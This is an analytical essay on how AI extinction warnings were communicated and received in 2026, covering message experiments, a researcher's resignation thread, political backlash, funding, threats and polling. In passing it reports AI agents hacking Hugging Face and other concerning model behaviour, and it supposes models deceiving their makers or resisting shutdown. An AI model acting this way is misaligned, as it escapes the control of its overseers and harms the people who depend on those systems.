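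The order of the message may matter as much as its content. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservatives and liberals, who recorded their reactions with dials. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most compelling case for safety guardrails began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face hack, and ended with future catastrophe. The hack gave communicators a real event to put between the familiar harms and the extreme ones. Yudkowsky and Soares had no such event when they wrote their book. These were focus groups rather than a randomised trial, and supporting guardrails is a much weaker position than supporting a worldwide halt.

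Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, changed the wording while keeping the substance the same. Some of their 815 American participants read that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The change in wording made little or no difference to their opinions. A separate group of 97 read three frightening articles about the dangers of AI, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. These readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing.

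Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style. That seems to favor Soares, but the results were inconclusive on whether the frightening articles made people more worried about losing control of AI, the subject of his book. The result on safety testing is also uncertain, because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, which could account for some of the change.

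An earlier experiment with 1,200 Americans is more useful here because it varied the emotional tone of a warning about catastrophic risk from AI. A fearful appeal did most to raise people's sense of the danger and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful one did most to increase support for regulation, apparently because it persuaded people that regulation could work. Fear therefore seems to suit MIRI's campaign to stop AI development, and hope the moderates' campaign for better rules. But emotional tone is different from bluntness, since a fearful message can be hedged and a hopeful one can be blunt.

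Advice about who should deliver the message is mostly guesswork. Von Wendt wanted Yudkowsky on stage to make Bengio look reasonable. In *MIRI Task 01042026* (2026), a trial assignment for a communications job at MIRI, Maryam Mazraei instead proposed using Yudkowsky to get attention and Soares to explain the argument to a wider audience. Either plan could work, but neither von Wendt nor Mazraei had tested theirs.

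None of these experiments shows that MIRI should soften its message, or that the moderates should copy it. A better test would give people the same short argument, attributed to Yudkowsky, Bengio or an unknown engineer, and end it by saying either that AI will kill everyone or that there is a one in five chance it will. A month later, researchers would ask participants what they believed and whether they had done anything about it. Hou and colleagues offered $16.50 for each of their 900 responses, or about $15,000 in all, so people worried about human extinction could easily afford a similar experiment.

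## The 2026 resignation thread and the backlash against it

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added that this was "not a marketing stunt". His warning was much shorter than the book and reached far more people. Within a week, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, and the president had described the danger as a hoax.

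### The thread and the reply

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from an enormous amount of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a self-improving superintelligence. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and Coxon didn't think private companies should make that decision alone.

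Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, according to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups about his plan and asked them to share the thread, which Lambert considers normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan came out the same day. Lambert concedes that this looked like a well-executed campaign, but he calls it "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved knew how far the thread would spread.

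Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon.

Hubinger's reply was stronger evidence than the thread. A critic could say that Coxon was young, had only recently joined Anthropic and wanted attention. Similar criticisms are harder to make of Hubinger, a senior employee who was keeping his job and had just said publicly that his employer had no plan.

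However, readers could easily combine the two statements into a claim neither man had made. Coxon gave no probability, and Hubinger's was for a later date than Coxon's. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure was also a personal guess, at least twice the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, which set no deadline. Coxon had written of "the people building AI" as if they all agreed. Lambert thinks many employees of the leading labs share Coxon's views, but he isn't sure they are a majority.

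### Congress reacts

In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) reported that the members of Congress who called for action were mostly Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Republican Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in every AI system. Moran was more cautious than Lieu and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell had argued in 2019 about whether a kill switch would work.

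Those who set the House schedule showed less urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, partly because its members would make the effort to learn about the subject.

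Outside Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen took up the warning in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling anyone what to do. Coxon gave part of an answer on Fox News, saying that countries had to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous. But that cooperation is a job for governments and doesn't give a worried viewer much to do.

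### Why this warning spread

More senior people had said much the same before Coxon. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023. The table compares Coxon's warning with three others that Lichtenberg discusses, and shows which of the proposed causes were already present.

| Warning | Date | Views on X | Majority against data centres? | After the Hugging Face hack? |
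|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Just forming | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | No comparable figure | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 173 million by 25 September | Yes | Yes |

X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the 173 million views of Coxon's thread came from fewer than 173 million people. Lichtenberg mistakes views for accounts when he writes of more than 100 million accounts. Even so, Coxon's thread had about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

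Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. During 2026, people outside the industry began to think they should pay attention to AI, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and its models produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Coxon's warning happened to come after this change, and it spread because it was frightening, and frightening stories are the simplest and the hardest to ignore.

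Lichtenberg's rival explanation is that people were already angry about data centres. Polls in February and March 2026 were the first to find that most Americans opposed them. In the first three months of the year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. By September many people already disliked the industry because of their electricity bills, and Coxon, an insider, told them it was even worse than they thought.

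Both explanations fit the weak response to Leike and Sharma, but neither fits the response to *Pacing the Frontier* as well. More than a thousand employees signed it, including the head of Anthropic, in the month of the hack and well after opinion on data centres had turned, yet it had far less effect than Coxon's thread. The public may have become more receptive during August. But the wording also differed. The signatories warned that automated research could outrun people's ability to control it, while Coxon wrote that AI could kill us all. That counts in favour of MIRI's bluntness, although one thread can't show how much of the effect was due to the wording and how much to luck.

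Lichtenberg thinks luck could have played a large part. He draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. He also describes a related process, an information cascade, in which people reasonably copy one another. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, each person's private impression of it is right 70% of the time, and people announce their opinions one after another. If the first two say it is true, the third should agree even if her own impression is that it is false, because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the warning is false, there is a 9% chance that the first two will both be fooled, and a million people could then repeat their mistake.

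Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. It is also weak evidence of how many people were convinced, since plenty of people share a post to mock it.

### The Hoax Buster

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, although Musk had also called the uproar over Coxon a psy-op. Stock prices fell. On Monday President Trump responded with six posts on Truth Social. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he wrote in one of them, "I am the Hoax Buster," and said he was now breaking the hoax that AI would destroy the world and "Robots will be marching into our Cities". In another, he called the claim that AI would "take over the World" a hoax, as quoted in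 Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026).

Besides using ridicule, Trump argued that America must not lose an AI race with China, and he asked why AI companies would want regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. He called opponents of AI and data centres traitors and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

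The marching robots resembled those in *The Terminator*. President Trump also compared the AI warnings to the "Global Warming Scam". In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger had feared that AI risk might someday become politicised as climate change had.

But the politicians did not split neatly by party. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had just called the risk "scary as hell". *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing groups instead of two sides, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies six, including Trump supporters who distrust the AI industry. Republicans worried about AI in September therefore had allies in their party, though not the president.

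Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reported that, a week after his first posts, Trump again dismissed the idea of robots attacking people and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence". He met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), the force asked for a system for reporting incidents and commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". These risks overlapped with the danger Trump had called a hoax.

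### What the critics said

Other critics attacked Coxon personally. By 10 September, Lambert was objecting that people were scapegoating Coxon over his personal life and details of his X account. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, complained that national coverage had left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. This was a fair complaint, though besides his four months at Anthropic he had worked at OpenAI.

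Two weeks later, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) reported that the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. An unnamed source also said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. If this is right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, and the publicity was better organised than Lambert thought.

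Whether that matters depends on which of Coxon's claims we are judging. He said that people inside the labs believe AI could kill everyone, and he also said the danger is real. His honesty and experience are relevant to the first claim because he was asking the public to take his word for what his colleagues thought. That claim relied much less on his word once Hubinger, Marks and Benton had said the same under their own names. The second claim is about what future AI systems will do, and a publicist has no effect on whether it is true.

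The broader attack, on the people and money behind AI safety, began before the resignation. Dossier had described a "well-funded and pedigreed coalition" of "AI Doomers" aligned with effective altruism. On 21 September the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, published the most detailed version, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations find alarming incidents, philanthropists pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. In this account, some of the people involved had earlier tried to police speech on social media, and would now help decide which AI systems companies could build and what those systems could say.

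The loop is a real conflict of interest. An evaluator who gains authority whenever the public is frightened has a reason to find frightening things, so we should want people outside the loop to check the results. This criticism gives us a reason to trust some of the evidence for the warnings less. But it can't explain the most alarming incident of the year, since OpenAI itself reported that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On 17 September, the day Coxon appeared on the PBS NewsHour, OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

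The Foundation for Freedom Online also complains that the chief executive of METR, which tests AI systems, has argued for open borders, but that view is irrelevant to how long a task an AI can complete.

*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) is a software engineer's account of how these communities behave. Duncan writes that many of the loudest warnings come from the rationalists, a 25-year-old internet subculture that overlaps with effective altruism and prides itself on clear thinking. He describes psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a breakaway sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. He also describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, at which nearly 500 people watched the chandeliers go dark one by one and the organiser told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it."

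Duncan asks whether members of the community that the sect broke away from should be given power over AI, since its alumni work in the labs, the safety institutes and the foundations that fund them. The sect's crimes may be evidence on that question, though they are not evidence about AI itself. He describes the alumni as "a social scene" of overlapping friends, lovers and funders, and doesn't claim that they conspire.

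This part of his essay does bear on whether the warning is true. If 20 people learned an argument from the same few teachers and talk mainly to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of 20 people who reached it separately. Lambert makes a similar point about the labs, where he says employees work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Both have good reason to discount agreement among Anthropic employees, but less reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades in academic research and became worried late.

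### Does the alarm help the labs?

Many critics revived the 2023 charge that talk of extinction is good marketing. Josh Marshall, writing from the left in Talking Points Memo (*Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*), found it bizarre that the AI industry calls its product essential and inevitable while saying it might exterminate us within a few years.

It is bizarre for people at AI companies to issue these warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings a sales pitch. According to Duncan, who has no wish to flatter him, Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity two months before it would have vested. Hubinger told customers and regulators that his company had no plan for its most important problem. Trump thought regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, while other critics thought the companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from competition. Both theories can't be true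 of the same rule.

The leading labs don't agree among themselves either. OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slower pace in September, but its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to a political group that fights AI regulation. His donations would undermine any plan by OpenAI to get itself regulated by stirring up fear.

### Arguments about the danger itself

Some critics argued that the warning was wrong, rather than attacking the people who gave it. *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (Issues & Insights, 2026) compares Coxon's prediction with Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would soon be starving to death. Failed predictions like Ehrlich's are a good reason to start out sceptical. They don't show much more than that, because nobody would be alive to report a prediction of human extinction that had come true. The editorial also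 quotes Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless we stopped using fossil fuels within five years. As quoted, the five years were a deadline for acting, so the fact that we are still here doesn't refute the claim.

Lambert has a better argument. He thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. Coxon's fear depends on AI improving itself faster and faster, which Lambert expects to be "lossy" because people still have to make decisions and share out computing power, and AI remains weak in some areas. If AI instantly did nine-tenths of the work of building a model and people did the rest at their usual speed, progress would be ten times as fast, but adding more AI could not speed it up further. Someone who shares Coxon's fear would reply that AI will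 take over the last tenth as well. This disagreement is about technology and doesn't depend on anyone's social ties or wealth.

The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, but not for panic. The argument about extinction tended to crowd out this position.

### Ten thousand posts

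Tyler Johnston (2026) asked the critics' own question about the critics themselves in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic on 25 September. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including criticism of METR and claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety is tied to the "woke left", and that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine spiked straight after Coxon resigned.

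Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for it. He names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, as well as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, and the *All-In* podcast. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who think fears about AI are hype.

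Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that Johnston founded to campaign for stricter standards at AI companies. His work shouldn't be ignored, but his method needs a close look because he is investigating his opponents.

He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he was certain to find that they promoted them. He can't tell from this sample how much of the backlash they produced. Suppose they wrote 3,000 hostile posts. That would be 60% of the backlash if people on X wrote 5,000 such posts in total, but only 1% if they wrote 300,000. A better method would be to take a random sample of all the hostile posts and then check who wrote them.

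An AI tool sorting the posts may also confuse one that mocks the phrase "doomer cult" with one that uses it sincerely, and the only way to learn how often that happens is to check a few hundred posts by hand. The spikes are hard to interpret because nearly everyone who writes about AI wrote more that week, so the number of attacks would have risen even if their share of all posts had stayed the same.

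Johnston's evidence shows that accounts with ties to the industry and the government amplified the attacks, and in some cases he can name the group and its donors. This is useful to anyone who thought those accounts belonged to ordinary members of the public, but it doesn't show that the accounts were working together. If a company had sent them all the same instructions on 8 September, they would have started posting that day, but so would several dozen annoyed people who had read the same news. Besides, Leading the Future exists to oppose AI regulation, so its silence would have been strange.

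We can test Johnston's method on Coxon's thread by looking at the accounts that did most to spread it. Many would surely belong to AI safety groups, some of which share donors. By Johnston's reasoning, that would suggest a campaign, and Pirate Wires concluded much the same. Johnston partly accepts the parallel, writing that the accusation fits the accusers "just as much as it fits their targets".

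In November, Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It identified more than 80 influencers whose links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the article they were promoting. This was evidence of coordination, because independent people would be unlikely to share a tracking address by accident. Dowdell connected the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays people for clicks and sign-ups. He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and most of the posts did not say that anyone had paid for them. One post that disclosed payment named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz.

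This is much better evidence than a list of people who said similar things in the same week. But most of these campaigns promoted chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and payments for those posts don't show that anyone paid for the attacks on Coxon.

In April, Johnston had come across the case of Michael Chen, a reporter who had emailed an AI safety advocate to ask for comment on a Tennessee bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* concluded that Chen was a bot. Chen's site published attacks on critics of the AI industry, and Johnston found links between it and a consulting firm central to Leading the Future's political operation.

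### Who had more money?

Each side correctly accuses the other of being rich. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. On the other side, Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

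By the autumn the safety side was outspending its opponents on elections. Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter. Gage counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs on the 2026 midterms as of 6 November. Groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million of this, or 61%, and groups opposed to regulation spent $27.9 million.

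The 61% includes populist groups, which Gage treats as a separate faction from AI safety. It also covers only money that super PACs spent for or against candidates, so it omits grants to research institutes and journalists on one side and payments to influencers on the other. Still, it is hard to argue after November that AI safety advocates are a few volunteers facing a wealthy industry, or that the industry is the victim of a uniquely well-funded campaign. The totals provide no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

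### Threats and violence

Some of the hostility to AI had already turned violent. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Officers found a document that advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty.

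Five days later, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's building and showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he had to warn someone. Police made no arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes the incident, based on records of it, along with several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. That same month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of its staff.

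These threats are a serious problem for anyone who wants to speak bluntly about extinction, because someone who believes that a particular executive is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. In 2022, some effective altruists feared that plain speaking would lead to lawbreaking. But not every threat stems from talk of extinction. The man who threatened the children was angry about an alleged theft, and other people are angry about jobs or electricity prices.

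Ellis and colleagues wrote that the threats were making executives reconsider their security and how they talked about their products to a wary public. The threats may have made executives more careful for a while, but didn't stop them from talking about catastrophe. In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for a slower pace, and Hubinger wrote under his own name that AI could kill all humans. Safety advocates didn't become noticeably quieter either. Kokotajlo went on one of the most popular podcasts in the world, and Coxon took his warning to Fox News and PBS.

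However, we can only count the people who spoke. Abuse left some scientists less willing to talk to the media about COVID-19, and threats may have had the same effect in AI. An engineer who read about the firebomb in April and decided not to post in September would not appear in any of these stories.

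## What the public believed after the 2026 warnings

The number of views of Jacob Coxon's thread doesn't show what people thought of it. Several pollsters asked Americans and Britons about AI in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the results of one of these polls, by Politico. Its headline was based on the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

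Polls about AI can measure several things. Salience is how much the issue is on people's minds. Concern is how worried they say they are once a pollster has raised it. Estimated likelihood is how probable they think a catastrophe is. Understanding is whether they know why AI might be dangerous. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% may still care more about rent when voting, and may think the danger comes from robots that hate people.

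### How likely people think extinction is

The research firm Public First ran the Politico poll online among 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

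These answers are hard to turn into probabilities. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable, which one person might call moderate and another very small. "Almost certain" is also ambiguous, because someone can be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, as nuclear weapons could, without expecting it to happen.

Between 29 May and 3 June, before the September warnings, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a stricter question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The difference between this 27% and Politico's 63% doesn't show that belief in the danger rose over the summer, since someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction doesn't necessarily think extinction is likely. The nearest Politico figure is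 the 37% who said "almost certain" or "significant", but it comes from a different question put to all adults rather than voters.

A weaker claim gets much more agreement. In August 2023, when AI was far less capable, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed it could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to a YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Advocates can quote this kind of question to show that the public is alarmed, and sceptics can quote The Argument's.

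YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain, two days after Coxon resigned, whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Two people who both put the chance at 2% could give opposite answers. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50. Deadlines make the answers easier to interpret, because a person can think extinction is nearly impossible by 2033 and quite possible by 2073.

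### How worried people are

The highest figure for concern came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026. In that poll, 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

YouGov has the longest record on this subject. Since 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, it asked 20,810 adults, and at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more of them than AI did. The table shows how the answers changed over the next two years. YouGov (2023) is the source for November 2023, MarketingProfs reported the 2024 poll, and YouGov (2025) gives both 2025 figures.

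| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | — | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, while AI improved quickly. This fits the prediction in *Everything's normal until it's not* that people would get used to each new ability. But concern rose again in the first half of 2025, so people don't simply grow calmer with time.

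This table leaves out Quinnipiac's 73% because its question differs too much from YouGov's to show that concern rose by 30 points. Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asked about concern that it "will cause" the end of the human race. It takes less to be concerned about the first. YouGov also let people say they weren't sure, and 11% did in November 2023. Leaving them out raises that poll's 43% to about 48%, so they explain only a small part of the difference. The rest could come from the wording, a real change in opinion, or differences in how the pollsters found their participants.

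The word "concerned" is ambiguous in both polls. One person might say she is very concerned because she thinks extinction is likely. Another might think it is very unlikely but give the same answer because the death of everyone would be so terrible. The second person is reasoning much as Huw Price recommends, but the two answers look the same in the results.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This question is closer to the alignment problem, although "harm" could mean anything from a deleted file to extinction. The public was also optimistic about what AI would do for science.

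### How much AI matters to them

Few American voters name AI as one of the country's most important issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% named it as the first or second most important, compared with 6% for the environment and climate change and 8% for crime.

In its poll, The Argument asked the same people how likely they thought extinction from AI was and what their top issues were. While 27% thought extinction was likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both. So about 7% of the people who thought extinction was likely treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made very little difference to what people wanted politicians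 to work on.

Some of the 27% may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may think that nothing can be done, or that extinction is a problem for the next century. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compared this with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

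Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) found that by March AI was 30th of 40 and still rising fastest. The firm used maxdiff, which shows people a few issues at a time and asks them to choose between them. This gives a finer ranking than asking for one or two top issues, because it can detect an issue moving from 35th place to 30th even if nobody names it first.

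*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that another Blue Rose report on AI was a Democratic Party messaging document. That report's last slide covered which arguments increase support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be careful with the firm's questions about corporate greed and job losses. It matters less for the ranking, since a firm that wanted to make AI look like a winning issue would be unlikely to rank it 30th, and two other pollsters also found it near the bottom. The claim that AI was rising faster than any other issue depends more on Blue Rose.

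All these measures of salience predate Coxon's resignation. The events of September may have made AI a higher priority for the public, but neither Quinnipiac's 73% nor Politico's 63% shows that they did. In June, many people already thought AI would probably end humanity but had other priorities.

### Misuse, lost jobs or misalignment?

Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Misuse by humans was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents were for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% had no opinion.

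Although 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, only 33% named autonomous AI as the greater worry. Even if everyone in the second group also belonged to the first, at least 40% of adults, more than half of those concerned about human survival, did not name autonomous AI as the greater worry.

These people weren't necessarily confused. Misuse could be as deadly as a rogue machine, as in Michael Nielsen's example of the doomsday cult, and it's easier to picture because everyone has heard of criminals and terrorists. But the two dangers need different remedies. Checking customers' identities might keep a terrorist away from a powerful model, but it wouldn't stop a model from deceiving its makers.

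The 33% who worried more about autonomous agents may not understand the alignment problem either. Some may have been thinking of something like Stuart Russell's coffee robot and others of the Terminator, but both groups would have given Quinnipiac the same answer.

Job losses are more familiar than either. In December 2025, 77% of 1,000 registered voters told Napolitan News Service (2025) they were concerned that AI would take jobs, up nine points since June 2023. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decisions, asked Americans about 16 concerns. The possibility that AI systems might suffer worried them least, by a clear margin. A list like this shows which dangers worry people once they are described, but not which ones people would have thought of themselves or whether they could explain how any of them might come about.

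Polls provide some evidence of whether the public accepts the first step of the argument for AI risk, that companies will build systems more capable than people. In early 2026, 19% of Americans told YouGov that some technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually. About two-thirds therefore accept something like the first step. AI researchers argue more about the later steps, which concern the system's goals and whether it would resist correction, but none of these polls covered them.

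Pollsters sometimes ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing their understanding. In the YouGov survey from late 2024, 36% of all adults were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. This resembles Severin Field's finding that AI experts who knew more about safety research were more worried. But anyone can claim to know a great deal about AI, and someone who has watched several alarming videos may sincerely believe that they do.

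A pollster could easily test whether people really understand instrumental convergence by describing an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market and asking whether it would try to stop people from switching it off. Those who said yes would then choose a reason: it would be angry, it would want to be free, it would be afraid to die, or it couldn't make money while switched off. Only the last answer shows that they understand the idea. An open question, such as "How might AI cause human extinction?", would be better, because people couldn't guess the right answer from a list. The pollster would have to pay somebody to sort the replies, and the UCL survey of researchers showed that the results can depend heavily on the sorting.

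### Has the fear become partisan?

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* suggests that the politicisation Andrew Critch and David Krueger feared in 2020 has begun. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

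Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point change in the gap between liberals and conservatives. If each poll had included 300 people from each group, the margin of error on that change would be about 11 points.

However, conservatives did not become less worried. More than four in ten were still concerned that AI could end humanity, even though a Republican president had called the idea a hoax. A politician who took up the issue could find plenty of support on the right.

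The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" of it. They differed somewhat more on whether to pause development, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted.

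A few days later the gap looked much wider. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. But "the risks of AI" covers far more than extinction, and some of these Democrats may have been thinking about the environmental effects of data centres. In YouGov's survey from early 2026, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and the parties differed by 26 points on both inequality and discrimination.

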